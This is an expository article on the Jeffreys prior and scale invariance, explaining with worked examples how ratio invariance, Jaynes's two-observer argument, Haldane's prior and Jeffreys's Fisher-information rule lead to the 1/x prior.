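# The Jeffreys prior and scale invariance: how ratio-invariant priors lead to a logarithmic scale for information

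## Prior probabilities and why a flat prior depends on how a quantity is expressed

In Bayesian statistics, an investigator expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity as probabilities and revises them as data come in. The starting probabilities are called the prior, and past experiments often supply them. Harold Jeffreys (1891–1989), a Cambridge geophysicist, proposed the Jeffreys prior for cases where the investigator knows almost nothing about the quantity and wants a prior that adds as little information as possible. For a positive quantity of unknown size x, he used a density proportional to 1/x, which is equivalent to a flat density for the logarithm of x.

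A simpler idea is to spread the prior evenly over the possible values of the quantity itself. Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, describes this as the standard method of statistical analysis for over 150 years, until about 1930. Berger's main objection is that the answers change with how the investigator chooses to express the unknown.

### Bayes' rule, surprisal and bits

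Suppose a drawer holds two dice, one with four faces and one with twelve. Someone takes out a die at random, rolls it out of sight and reports a 3. Before the report each die has a prior probability of 1/2. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, here 1/4 for the four-faced die and 1/12 for the other. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis) / P(data)

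The numerators are 1/8 and 1/24. Their sum, 1/6, is P(data), and dividing by it gives posterior probabilities of 3/4 for the four-faced die and 1/4 for the twelve-faced one. If the same die is rolled again and shows a 2, the posterior from the first roll becomes the prior for the second, and the probability of the four-faced die rises to 9/10.

Jeffreys liked to write Bayes' rule as a proportionality, posterior ∝ prior × likelihood, as Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) note in *Harold Jeffreys' Theory of Probability revisited*, a reader's guide to his main book. This form shows that only the ratio of the priors matters. Prior weights of 5 and 5 give the same posterior as 1/2 and 1/2, because dividing by the total at the end removes any common factor.

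Logarithms turn these products into sums. The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. An event of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one of probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The surprisals of independent events add. Rolling a 3 has a surprisal of 2 bits with the four-faced die and about 3.58 bits with the twelve-faced die. The difference, about 1.58 bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 3, the factor by which the roll shifted the odds between the dice.

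### Densities and the change of variables

Unlike a die roll, a length has infinitely many possible values, and the probability that it is exactly 1.5 metres is normally zero. We therefore describe a continuous quantity x with a probability density p(x), which is the probability per unit of x. The probability that x lies in a short interval of width dx is p(x) dx.

Now let y be the same quantity in another form, say the volume of a cube where x was its side. A short interval of x corresponds to a short interval of y, and since it is the same event, it has to keep the same probability. So p(y)|dy| = p(x)|dx|, or

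p(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|

The two p's are different functions, although they share a letter. The factor |dx/dy| corrects for how the change of variable stretches the scale. If x is a length in metres and y is the same length in centimetres, the factor is 1/100 everywhere, so a flat density stays flat at a hundredth of its height. If y is the cube of x, the factor varies with x, so a density that is flat in x is not flat in y.

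Anyone with a definite prior for the side can convert it into a prior for the volume without changing any probabilities. A problem arises only when a flat prior is meant to represent ignorance.

### The principle of indifference and the cube

Pierre-Simon Laplace based probability on cases about which we are equally uncertain, dividing the number of favourable cases by the total. John Maynard Keynes, who criticised the underlying idea, later gave it its usual name, the principle of indifference. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one over another. For a prize behind one of three doors, the principle gives each door a probability of 1/3, and hardly anyone objects. A decent argument for this answer is that swapping the labels on the doors does not change the problem, and Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by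 Formal Rules*, point out that only equal probabilities stay the same under every such swap.

For a continuous quantity, the probability a flat prior gives depends on how the quantity is expressed. If all we know about a cube is that its side is between 1 and 2, a flat prior on the side gives a probability of 0.5 that the side is under 1.5. The cube's volume is then between 1 and 8, and a side under 1.5 means a volume under 1.5³ = 3.375, so a flat prior on the volume gives a probability of 2.375/7, or about 0.339. Flat priors on the area of a face, or on the number of such cubes that would fit along a unit of length, give other probabilities again.

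| Quantity with the flat prior | Its range | The event "side under 1.5" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes per unit length | 0.5 to 1 | above 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Side | 1 to 2 | under 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Area of a face | 1 to 4 | under 2.25 | 0.417 |
| Volume | 1 to 8 | under 3.375 | 0.339 |

The two priors disagree because, by the change-of-variables rule, a flat density of 1/7 on the volume corresponds to a density of 3s²/7 on the side s, which is four times as high at s = 2 as at s = 1. A flat prior on the volume therefore favors large sides. A flat prior on a suitable power of the side can give any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The surprisal changes too, from 1 bit with a flat prior on the side to 1.56 bits with a flat prior on the volume, so a measure of information based on a flat prior also depends on how the quantity is expressed.

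Versions of this puzzle go back to Joseph Bertrand in 1889. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides from 0 to 1 foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether the flat prior is over side length, face area or volume. The entry calls this result disastrous for the classical theory, since one event cannot have two probabilities.

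Indifference can also give conflicting answers when the number of cases is finite. Kass and Wasserman repeat Glenn Shafer's example about life near the star Sirius. If the alternatives are "life" and "no life", indifference gives life a probability of 1/2. Splitting "no life" into "planets but no life" and "no planets" lowers that probability to 1/3. Kass and Wasserman do not think this matters much in practice, because a scientist can usually say which division of the cases is sensible. They also cite Stephen Stigler's reading of Laplace, in which Laplace assumed that the problem already came in a form that made the cases equally likely. That is a fair defence of Laplace, but it doesn't help someone who has a cube and doesn't know which form to start from.

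The continuous version of this problem appears in Laplace's study of the proportion p of births that are female. He used a flat prior on p between 0 and 1, but births can be described equally well by the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Duke University's course notes, *The Jeffreys Prior*, show that the flat prior on p becomes a hump on the log-odds scale, with density 0.25 at even odds and only about 0.018 at log-odds of 4 (p near 0.98). According to the notes, R. A. Fisher and others used this dependence on scale to criticize Bayesian inference as a whole, and the criticism nearly ended it in the early twentieth century.

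The choice of which quantity to give a flat prior matters a lot when there are few data. Berger notes that nineteenth-century analysts described the spread of normally distributed errors in at least four ways: by the standard deviation σ, by σ², by 1/σ² and by log σ. With five measurements and a flat prior on the mean, the 95 per cent interval for the mean is about three times as wide if the prior on the spread is flat in σ² as it is if that prior is flat in 1/σ². With fifty measurements, the difference is only about 4 per cent. Jeffreys thought that any ordinary change of prior made about as much difference as one extra observation, which is a small effect unless there are only a handful of observations.

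### Location, scale and infinite total weight

The unknowns in these problems come in different kinds, and two of them matter especially for what Jeffreys did.

A location parameter shifts the distribution of the data without changing its shape. The University of Helsinki's *The logic of uninformative improper prior for σ2* describes this as a density for a measurement x that depends only on x − μ, where μ is the location. An example is the unknown true length in a series of measurements with a known error distribution. A scale parameter σ stretches the distribution, so the density depends only on the ratio x/σ, apart from a factor 1/σ that keeps the total probability at 1. The standard deviation of the errors and the mean lifetime of a radioactive atom are both scale parameters. Moving the zero of the measuring instrument adds a constant to a location parameter, while changing the unit multiplies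 a scale parameter by a constant.

A location can often be any real number. A flat density over the whole real line has infinite area under it, so no rescaling can bring the total to 1. A prior whose total weight is infinite is called improper. The 1/x prior on all positive numbers is also improper.

An improper prior can be used in calculations because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios of prior weights, as in the dice example, and an improper prior still has those ratios. For n normal measurements with a known standard deviation σ, the flat prior on the mean leads to a normal posterior centred on the average of the data, with standard deviation σ/√n. The condition in the Duke notes is that the posterior must have a finite total for every possible set of data. If the total is infinite, there is no posterior distribution.

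### How Jeffreys came to the problem

Jeffreys came to priors through the philosophy of science. Between 1919 and 1923 he and Dorothy Wrinch wrote three papers on probability and scientific inference, hoping to use probability theory to explain how evidence supports a scientific law. According to MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability*, they were influenced by Keynes and the Cambridge logician William Ernest Johnson. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) credit these papers with the idea of giving a general law some prior probability of its own, because otherwise no amount of data could make it probable.

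Jeffreys's first book on the subject, *Scientific Inference* (1931), held that a proposition has exactly one probability on given data, and that a person who assigns another is wrong in the way that a person can be wrong about a proof. On that view the cube example is a serious problem, because there should be a single correct state of ignorance about the cube and the principle of indifference produces several.

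Jeffreys later softened his position. Kass and Wasserman found that the passage is absent from the second edition of *Scientific Inference*, and that by 1955 he was comparing the choice of a prior to the choice of units of measurement, which scientists can settle by international agreement. On this view, a rule for choosing priors has to be consistent and work well, but nobody has to prove that it is the only one possible.

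*Theory of Probability* (1939) made the method usable. Dennis Lindley, who attended Jeffreys's lectures in 1946–47, recalled in a *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) that the book's main aim was to give scientists tools for their observations. Jeffreys chose priors according to the range of the unknown quantity. He used a flat density for a quantity that can be any real number, and 1/σ for one that can be any positive number, typically a standard deviation. His chief reason was that 1/σ keeps its form when σ is replaced by σ² or any other power. He gave the example of the charge e of the electron, which some experiments measure directly while others measure e². Robert and colleagues note that Lhoste had made the same argument in 1923. Jeffreys kept the flat density for a bounded interval, so these rules do not resolve the case of a cube with a side between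 1 and 2.

Jeffreys (1946), *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, gave a more ambitious answer. It builds the prior from the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data can distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown, and gives equivalent priors however the unknown is expressed. The Royal Society's two referees had reservations. Aitken (1945), in *Referee's report by Alexander Craig Aitken*, recommended publication but admitted that Jeffreys's point of view was remote from his own. Whittaker (1945), in *Referee's report by Edmund Taylor Whittaker*, was not greatly impressed, complained about the untidy manuscript, and said he did not know the subject well enough to make a definite recommendation. When Lindley asked Jeffreys in 1983 what his major contribution had been, Jeffreys named his significance tests rather than his priors for estimation.

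### Two things called "the Jeffreys prior"

Because of this history, the name "Jeffreys prior" is ambiguous. Some writers use it for the 1/x prior, the particular density for a positive quantity. Others, probably most statisticians today, use it for any prior produced by Jeffreys's general rule of 1946, which takes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information and gives different priors for different kinds of data.

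The general rule often agrees with the 1/x prior. For the standard deviation of normal data with a known mean, both give 1/σ. If the mean is also unknown, the general rule gives 1/σ² for the mean and standard deviation together. Jeffreys noticed this himself, rejected the result and went back to 1/σ.

They also differ for counts. Suppose the data are the number of radioactive decays in a minute and the unknown is the average number α. Jeffreys first used the prior 1/α, but his general rule gives 1/√α. The 1/α prior puts the same weight on averages from 1 to 10 as on averages from 10 to 100, while the 1/√α prior puts about 3.2 times as much weight on the higher range.

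## How ratio invariance fixes the 1/x density

A change of unit multiplies every value of a quantity by the same number. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes showed that this fact and one consistency requirement are enough to produce the 1/x prior. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) states the requirement that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Jaynes conceded that this may look too trivial to be useful.

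### Two watches and one rate

Jaynes's example is a process in which events happen at random at a steady average rate λ, such as the decays in a lump of radioactive material. The probability of seeing n events in a time t is

P(n) = e^(−λt) (λt)ⁿ / n!

The rate and the time enter this formula only through their product λt, which is a pure number.

Two observers, X and X′, observe the same material with watches that run at different speeds. While the watch of X′ advances by t′, the watch of X advances by t = qt′. Both count the same events, so λt = λ′t′, and therefore λ′ = qλ. If X measures in seconds and X′ in minutes, q is 60, and 2 decays per second for X are 120 per minute for X′.

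Let f be the prior density of X for λ, and g the prior density of X′ for λ′. "Between 2 and 2.01 per second" and "between 120 and 120.6 per minute" describe the same event, so the change-of-variables rule gives f(λ) dλ = g(λ′) dλ′, and since dλ′ = q dλ,

f(λ) = q g(qλ)

Suppose that neither observer has any idea of the time scale. What X knows about the rate per second is then exactly what X′ knows about the rate per minute, which is nothing, and Jaynes's requirement makes f and g the same function:

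f(λ) = q f(qλ)

This equation has to hold for every positive λ and every positive q. So for any λ we can pick q = 1/λ, which makes qλ equal to 1 and leaves

f(λ) = f(1)/λ

The density f(λ) = f(1)/λ satisfies the equation q f(qλ) = f(λ), since q × f(1)/(qλ) = f(1)/λ. The constant f(1) is arbitrary, because a constant factor in a prior cancels in Bayes' rule.

Taking logarithms gives the same result. Since ln λ′ = ln λ + ln q, changing the unit shifts ln λ by a constant. Kass and Wasserman describe the corresponding argument for shifts, in which one statistician records a measurement and a second adds a constant to it. If both must use the same prior for the unknown mean, that prior must be flat. By the same argument, the density for ln λ must be flat, which makes the density for λ proportional to 1/λ.

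### Which premise does the work

The first equation, f(λ) = q g(qλ), only converts an opinion about the rate from one unit to another, without restricting what that opinion can be. For example, the equation could hold if X firmly believed that the rate is near 2 per second and X′ believed just as firmly that it is near 120 per minute.

The restriction comes from setting f = g, a step that fails if the observers know anything about the scale. If both have heard that the rate is roughly 2 per second, X will centre a prior on 2 and X′ will centre one on 120, so f and g will differ. Jaynes called this reasoning indifference between problems, as opposed to the older indifference between events. It requires judging only whether the two observers face the same problem, not whether a rate of 1 to 2 is as likely as a rate of 2 to 3.

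Some Bayesians reject this step. For a subjectivist in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, two reasonable people may hold different priors on the same information, so f and g need not match. Jaynes thought that probability in this personal sense belonged to psychology. Kass and Wasserman write that a subjectivist has no pressing need for a way to express ignorance. The derivation therefore has little force for anyone who doesn't already want a prior for ignorance.

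The equation also has to hold for *every* q. If the only possible units were seconds, minutes and hours, q could only be 60 or a power of 60, and other densities would pass. One is

(2 + sin(2π ln λ / ln 60)) / λ

because multiplying λ by 60 takes the sine through exactly one cycle. This density has bumps at particular rates, so it contains information about the scale that happens to be invisible in those three units. Adding days, with their factor of 24, is already enough to exclude every continuous alternative. No whole power of 60 equals a whole power of 24, and a continuous function that repeats at both spacings has to be constant. The idealisation to all possible units is thus less demanding than it looks.

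### Equal weight for equal ratios

The weight that the 1/x prior gives to an interval from a to b is the area under the curve:

∫ dx/x from a to b = ln b − ln a = ln(b/a)

Under the 1/x density, the weight of an interval depends only on the ratio of its endpoints. The intervals from 1 to 2, from 10 to 20 and from 500 to 1000 all have weight ln 2, about 0.693. Multiplying both endpoints by the same positive number leaves the weight unchanged, which is what ratio invariance means.

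If we know that x lies between 1 and 1000, the total weight is ln 1000, about 6.91, and dividing each weight by it gives ordinary probabilities.

| Range of x | Flat prior | 1/x prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 to 100 | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 100 to 1000 | 90.1% | 33.3% |

Half of the probability lies below 500.5 under the flat prior and below 31.6 under the 1/x prior. The flat prior gives odds of about nine to one that x is in the top tenfold range. It also depends heavily on the upper limit. If we raise that limit from 1000 to 10,000, the flat prior puts 90 per cent of its probability between 1000 and 10,000, where it previously put none, and the probability of a value under 100 falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. With the 1/x prior, the probability of a value under 100 falls from two thirds to a half. The limits therefore still matter under the 1/x prior, but a careless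 choice does much less harm.

The same formula gives a single answer for the cube whose side is between 1 and 2. The probability that the side is under 1.5 is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 0.585. For the volume, it is ln 3.375 / ln 8. Cubing a number triples its logarithm, so the top and bottom of the fraction both triple and the answer is still 0.585. Face area and the number of cubes per unit length also give 0.585. Flat priors on the four quantities gave answers ranging from 0.339 to 0.667.

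Strictly, someone who knows the limits 1 and 2 is no longer ignorant of the scale. In a different unit the limits would be different numbers, so the two observers would not have the same information. Jaynes accepted that total ignorance of scale is an idealisation, since going from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy does not turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one. But he argued that the reasoning still holds within whatever range our ignorance covers. On this view, 0.585 is the answer for someone who knows the limits and nothing else about the scale. If we learned that the factory picks the side by spinning an evenly marked dial, the right answer would be 0.5.

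### Jeffreys's argument from powers, and what it misses

Jeffreys had reached the same density by asking what happens when a quantity is replaced by one of its powers. In the second edition of *Theory of Probability*, from 1948, one of his examples is the law connecting the mass and the volume of a substance. We can state it with the density (mass per volume) or with the specific volume (volume per mass), and each is the reciprocal of the other. There is no reason to prefer either, and with the 1/v prior there is no need to choose. If w is v raised to the power m, then

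dw/w = m dv/v

so a prior proportional to 1/v for v is a prior proportional to 1/w for w. The factor m is a constant and drops out. If v has known limits, it cancels exactly when we divide by the total weight, as it did for the cube. Jeffreys thought this bounded case was common. Someone who picks a measuring instrument already has a vague idea of the largest and smallest errors to expect, and he noted that cutting off the prior at such limits makes a negligible difference when the data point to a value well inside them.

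Lhoste made this argument before Jeffreys. Broemeling (2003), in *Studies in the history of probability and statistics XLVIII*, credits Lhoste with results for normal and binomial data much like those of Jeffreys and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and adds that the work remains largely unknown outside France.

Robert and colleagues criticise Jeffreys for overlooking transformations other than powers that turn one positive quantity into another. One example is w = ln(1 + v), which is positive whenever v is. A 1/v prior on v gives w the density e^w/(e^w − 1), which is close to 1/w for small w but almost flat for large w. They concede that a physicist has some reason to care more about powers, since the square of a length has a sensible unit and the arctangent of a length does not.

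Jaynes agreed with Jeffreys about the density and disagreed about the reason for it. No prior can keep its *form* under every change of variable, and it doesn't need to, because the change-of-variables rule already preserves its content. The useful question is which variable should have the 1/x form. Jeffreys's answer was roughly "any quantity that can take all positive values", and Jaynes produced a counterexample. Let μ be a location parameter, such as the unknown position of a point on a line, for which both sides accept a flat prior. Define a positive number θ by

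μ = θ − 1/θ

As θ runs from 0 to infinity, μ = θ − 1/θ takes every real value exactly once. A flat prior on μ corresponds to a density of 1 + 1/θ² on θ. That density gives the range from 10 to 100 about nine times the weight of the range from 1 to 10, while a 1/θ prior would give them equal weight. So 1/θ is the wrong prior here, even though θ is positive and completely unknown. Jaynes concluded that the 1/x density is justified when the unknown is a scale parameter, meaning that a change of unit multiplies it.

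I think Jaynes has the stronger argument. The power argument also fails to single out 1/v, because a density proportional to (ln v)²/v keeps its form too when v is replaced by any power of v.

That density is zero at v = 1, so it singles out a particular size, and a change of unit would move the zero to a different value of v.

### If a change of unit may rescale the prior

Jeffreys's second argument deals with units directly. If v is a length, its prior cannot contain something like sin v, because the sine of a length has no meaning. It also cannot contain a fixed length a to compare v with, because the prior would then give definite odds that v is less than a, and someone who knows nothing about v has no basis for such odds. The only densities left are powers, vⁿ.

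To choose among the powers vⁿ, Jeffreys compared the weight below some value a with the weight above it. If n is greater than −1, the weight below a is finite and the weight above it is infinite, so v is practically certain to exceed any number we name. If n is less than −1, the reverse holds, and v is practically certain to be smaller than any number we name. Both weights are infinite and their ratio is undetermined only when n = −1, which Jeffreys took to be the proper way of saying nothing about v. Robert and colleagues call this step indefensible. It treats infinite weights as if they were probabilities, and the same treatment makes 1/v assign probability zero to every finite interval. Jeffreys admitted this, but replied that zero probability does not mean impossibility.

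The first half of his argument raises a problem for Jaynes as well. A change of unit leaves a flat prior flat and alters only its height, so if constant factors don't matter, the flat prior passes the test too. Suppose we ask only that the two observers' priors be proportional:

f(λ) = k(q) f(qλ)

where k(q) may be any positive number that depends on q. Setting λ = 1 gives k(q) = f(1)/f(q), and therefore

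f(1) f(qλ) = f(q) f(λ)

The continuous solutions are exactly the power laws f(λ) = f(1) λⁿ, for any n. Statisticians call this weaker condition relative invariance. Kass and Wasserman trace it to John Hartigan and note that it admits a much larger class of priors. In *Invariant Prior Distributions* (1964), Hartigan concluded that invariance rarely determines a prior exactly.

The weaker condition is hard to dismiss, since a prior with infinite total weight has no natural normalization. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, D'Agostini's guide for physicists, describes such functions as expressing relative beliefs about the possible values, and these are the same for two proportional priors. The observers also agree with each other. Suppose they count 3 decays in one minute.

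| Prior used by both observers | Posterior mean of X, per second | Posterior mean of X′, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.0667 | 4 |
| 1/√λ | 0.0583 | 3.5 |
| 1/λ | 0.05 | 3 |

In each row, the two figures are the same rate in different units. Observers who apply the same power law, each in their own unit, reach the same conclusion whatever the power. The middle row uses the prior that Jeffreys's general rule gives for counts, which is therefore invariant under changes of unit in this weaker sense.

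Requiring the two observers to give every range the same weight singles out 1/λ. Consider the range from 1 to 10 per minute. X′, who measures rates per minute and uses a flat density of height 1, gives it a weight of 9. X, who measures rates per second and also uses a flat density of height 1, sees the same range as 1/60 to 1/6 and gives it a weight of 0.15. With 1/λ, both give it ln 10. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) repeats the usual statement that the 1/x form is the only assignment that survives a multiplication of the scale. This is true only if "survives" means that the weights stay equal, not just proportional.

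Under a power-law prior λⁿ, each tenfold range has 10ⁿ⁺¹ times the weight of the one below it, whatever the unit. A flat prior therefore gives each range 10 times the weight of the one below, while 1/λ gives them all equal weight. Ignorance of the unit doesn't rule out unequal weights, so we need another reason to reject them. Jeffreys's argument from reciprocals can supply one. The average waiting time between decays is τ = 1/λ, and a prior of λⁿ on the rate is equivalent to a prior of τ^(−n−2) on the waiting time. If we require the same power for both, n must equal −n − 2, so n = −1. The weak condition on units and equal treatment of rates and waiting times therefore lead to 1/λ together, though neither does so alone. Someone who considers the rate more basic can still reject the second condition.

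### Odds and Haldane's prior

The same reasoning applies to an unknown probability θ, such as the chance that an experiment succeeds. A probability has no unit to change, but evidence rescales its odds, θ/(1 − θ), in a similar way. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods to give the new odds. In the dice example, the roll of 3 multiplied the odds on the four-faced die by 3.

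Jaynes saw that a prior for θ is awkward to interpret, because it looks like a probability of a probability. He therefore imagined a large population of people, each with a definite belief θ about the chance of success. They disagree because they have heard different things. One has read the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, another the *Daily Worker*, and so on. Everyone reasons correctly by Bayes' rule. Now everyone receives one more piece of evidence, which multiplies each person's odds by the same factor a:

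θ′ = aθ / (1 − θ + aθ)

With a = 3, beliefs move as follows.

| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 0.90 |

Jaynes defined total confusion as the state in which the population as a whole learns nothing from the evidence. Individuals change their minds, but the number of people with beliefs in any given range stays the same. People with beliefs between 0.25 and 0.5 move into the range from 0.5 to 0.75, so these two ranges must have held equal numbers to begin with. The ranges from 0.1 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.9 must have held the same number too. An even spread of beliefs doesn't meet this definition, because it would put 25 per cent of people between 0.5 and 0.75 and only 15 per cent between 0.75 and 0.9, and the evidence would raise the share in the upper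 range to 25 per cent.

Because evidence multiplies the odds, the condition is the functional equation for the two watches over again, with odds in place of the rate. The density of the odds o must be 1/o, which is flat in the log-odds. To turn this into a density for θ, we multiply by do/dθ = 1/(1 − θ)²:

f(θ) ∝ (1 − θ)/θ × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

Statisticians call this Haldane's prior. It comes from Haldane's "A note on inverse probability", which, according to Etz and Wagenmakers, was presented to the Cambridge Philosophical Society in December 1931 and published in 1932.

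The population argument has two weaknesses. First, Jaynes's formula allows a to depend on what each person already knows, but the derivation requires a to be the same for everyone. The people must therefore disagree about the experiment while agreeing completely about how strongly the new evidence bears on it. Second, no finite population can be in the required state unless everyone in it is already certain. Each favourable piece of evidence moves people upwards, so there must be an endless supply of people near zero to replace them. This is the same problem as the infinite total weight of the 1/x prior.

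Jeffreys knew a shorter derivation of the same prior but distrusted it. The odds can be any positive number, so his rule for positive quantities gives them a 1/o prior. But other functions of θ, such as −ln(1 − θ), also run from zero to infinity, and applying the rule to that one gives a different prior, which isn't symmetrical between success and failure. Jaynes's derivation gives a reason to use the odds. Evidence multiplies the odds but does not multiply −ln(1 − θ), so only the odds behave like a scale parameter.

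Jaynes gave an example from chemistry in which Haldane's prior seems right. A chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound and has no idea whether it dissolves in water. When one small sample dissolves, the chemist concludes at once that the rest will too. Under a flat prior on θ, the probability that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3, and the probability that the next hundred all dissolve is 2/102, or about 2 per cent. Under Haldane's prior, the weight after one success is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches 1. Jaynes took this to match the chemist's inference.

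Robert and colleagues point out that when all the results so far are the same, Haldane's prior gives no proper posterior distribution, because the integral is infinite. At first, this did not trouble Jeffreys. In the 1930s he argued that a sample all of one type does make it very probable that everything is of that type, and that a single exception removes the infinity. In *Theory of Probability* he rejected the prior as too extreme.

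Once there has been at least one success and one failure, the difficulty disappears, and the posterior mean is the observed proportion. After 9 successes in 10 trials it is 0.9, whereas a flat prior gives 10/12, or 0.833. Updating Haldane's prior on one success and one failure gives the flat prior. Jaynes therefore took the flat prior to describe someone who knows that both outcomes can happen, and Haldane's prior to describe someone who isn't sure of that. Laplace's flat prior for the proportion of female births was reasonable on this reading, since he knew that both girls and boys are born.

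One can also reach the chemist's conclusion without infinite weights. Jeffreys suggested setting aside some prior probability for the hypothesis that all cases are alike. Robert and colleagues consider one half reasonable, which means a quarter for "always dissolves", a quarter for "never dissolves", and the remaining half spread evenly over the values in between. After one sample dissolves, the probability that all of them will is 1/2, and after ten it is about 0.85. This seems closer to what a chemist would say, and it makes explicit that the confidence comes from the chemist's existing belief that samples of one compound tend to behave alike.

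## Jeffreys's general rule and the role of Fisher information

Ratio invariance helps only when a change of unit, or something that acts like one, multiplies the unknown. Jeffreys wanted a rule that would work for any unknown and give the same answer whether the investigator uses the side of a cube or its volume, a probability or its odds. The rule he published in 1946 starts from the likelihood and assigns more prior density to values of the unknown that an experiment can measure more precisely.

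### Fisher information for one unknown

Let p(x | θ) be the probability of the data x when the unknown has the value θ. Take the logarithm and find its slope with respect to θ. A steep slope means that a small change in θ would make these data much more probable, or much less. If θ is the true value, the slope is positive for some possible data and negative for others. Its average is zero, because the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1 whatever θ is. The Fisher information, named after R. A. Fisher, is the average of the squared slope:

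I(θ) = E[(d log p(x | θ) / dθ)²]

Here E is the average over all the data the experiment could produce if θ were the true value. For smooth likelihoods, the Fisher information also equals −E[d² log p(x | θ) / dθ²], the average curvature of the log-likelihood. Berger, Bernardo and Sun use this second form in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*.

Take one toss of a coin whose chance of success is θ. A success has the log-likelihood log θ, with slope 1/θ, and a failure has log(1 − θ), with slope −1/(1 − θ). Weighting the squares by their probabilities gives

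I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information from one toss is 4 at θ = 0.5 and about 101 at θ = 0.01. Information from independent observations adds up, so 100 tosses give 100 times as much. With plenty of data, the typical error of a good estimate is about one over the square root of the total information. For 100 tosses, that is 0.05 at θ = 0.5 and about 0.01 at θ = 0.01.

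Jeffreys's general rule takes the prior proportional to the square root of the information:

f(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

For the coin, the prior density is about five times as high at 0.01 as at 0.5, and the typical error is about a fifth as large. An interval as wide as the typical error therefore gets roughly the same prior weight wherever it lies. Changing the number of tosses multiplies the prior by a constant, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

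### The proof of invariance

Suppose someone prefers to describe the same unknown by η, a smooth function of θ that never takes the same value twice. By the chain rule,

d log p/dθ = (d log p/dη) × (dη/dθ)

The factor dη/dθ does not depend on the data. Squaring both sides and averaging over the data gives I(θ) = I(η) (dη/dθ)², and therefore

√I(θ) = √I(η) |dη/dθ|

This is the change-of-variables rule for densities, so if two people apply the general rule separately, one to θ and the other to η, their priors will assign the same weight to every event. Wolpert, in *Statistical Inference*, argues from the curvature form instead. That derivation has an extra term, the slope multiplied by d²η/dθ², which drops out because the slope averages to zero.

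We can check this with the coin. The information from a toss about the log-odds is θ(1 − θ), so the rule gives the log-odds a density of √(θ(1 − θ)). To convert this to a density for θ, we multiply by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), the rate at which the log-odds change with θ, and get 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Applying the rule directly to θ gives the same density.

Jeffreys's general rule works for every smooth change of variable, whereas his argument for 1/x covered only powers of a quantity. The general rule lets the prior's form change with the variable while keeping the probabilities the same.

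Invariance alone does not require √I. We could multiply √I for the coin by the average surprisal of a toss, and the product would also transform correctly, because that average depends on the coin and not on how we label its bias. Kass and Wasserman point out that other invariant priors exist. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, Jeffreys offered little motivation for his choice beyond invariance. He arrived at I(θ) by approximating a distance between neighbouring probability distributions, and his book does not connect it with Fisher.

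Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, reviews one of the later arguments for √I. With a single unknown and a lot of data, √I is the prior that maximises the expected distance between prior and posterior, measured by the average change in log density. Ghosh also shows that using the chi-square divergence instead leads to a different prior that is just as invariant. The case for √I therefore depends partly on which measure of distance one finds natural.

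### Why the rule gives 1/σ for a scale parameter

If σ is a scale parameter, the density of a measurement x has the form h(x/σ)/σ for some fixed function h. Write u for the ratio x/σ. The slope of the log-likelihood is

d log p/dσ = −(1/σ) (1 + u h′(u)/h(u))

The ratio u has density h(u), which does not involve σ. The average square of the bracket is therefore a constant c that depends only on the shape h, so

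I(σ) = c/σ²

and the prior is proportional to 1/σ.

For a normal distribution with known mean, taken to be zero, h′(u)/h(u) = −u and c is the average of (1 − u²)². The average of u² is 1 and that of u⁴ is 3, so c = 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, and the information about σ is c/σ² = 2/σ². Berger and colleagues give the information about the variance σ² as 1/(2σ⁴). Multiplying this by (2σ)², the square of the derivative of σ² with respect to σ, gives 2/σ² again.

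Other shapes change only the constant, which is 1 for exponentially distributed lifetimes and 1/2 for the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. With 50 measurements, the typical error in the scale is about 10 per cent for normal data, 14 per cent for exponential data and 20 per cent for Cauchy data. The rule gives equal ratios equal weight because each of these percentages is the same whether the scale is a millimetre or a kilometre.

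We could also have predicted the agreement with ratio invariance without calculating anything. Suppose X measures in metres and X′ in centimetres. Multiplying every measurement by 100 only relabels the data, so it doesn't change the information about any given unknown. By the proof above, the two priors are related by f(σ) = q g(qσ) with q = 100. But the likelihood has the form h(x/σ)/σ in both units, and the general rule depends only on the likelihood, so it gives both observers the same function. Hence f(σ) = q f(qσ), which is the equation for the two watches, and its only solution is 1/σ.

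Jaynes had to assume that two equally ignorant observers should hold the same prior. If we accept Jeffreys's general rule, the equality of their priors follows from the form of the likelihood. Because this equality is strict, it excludes the other power laws.

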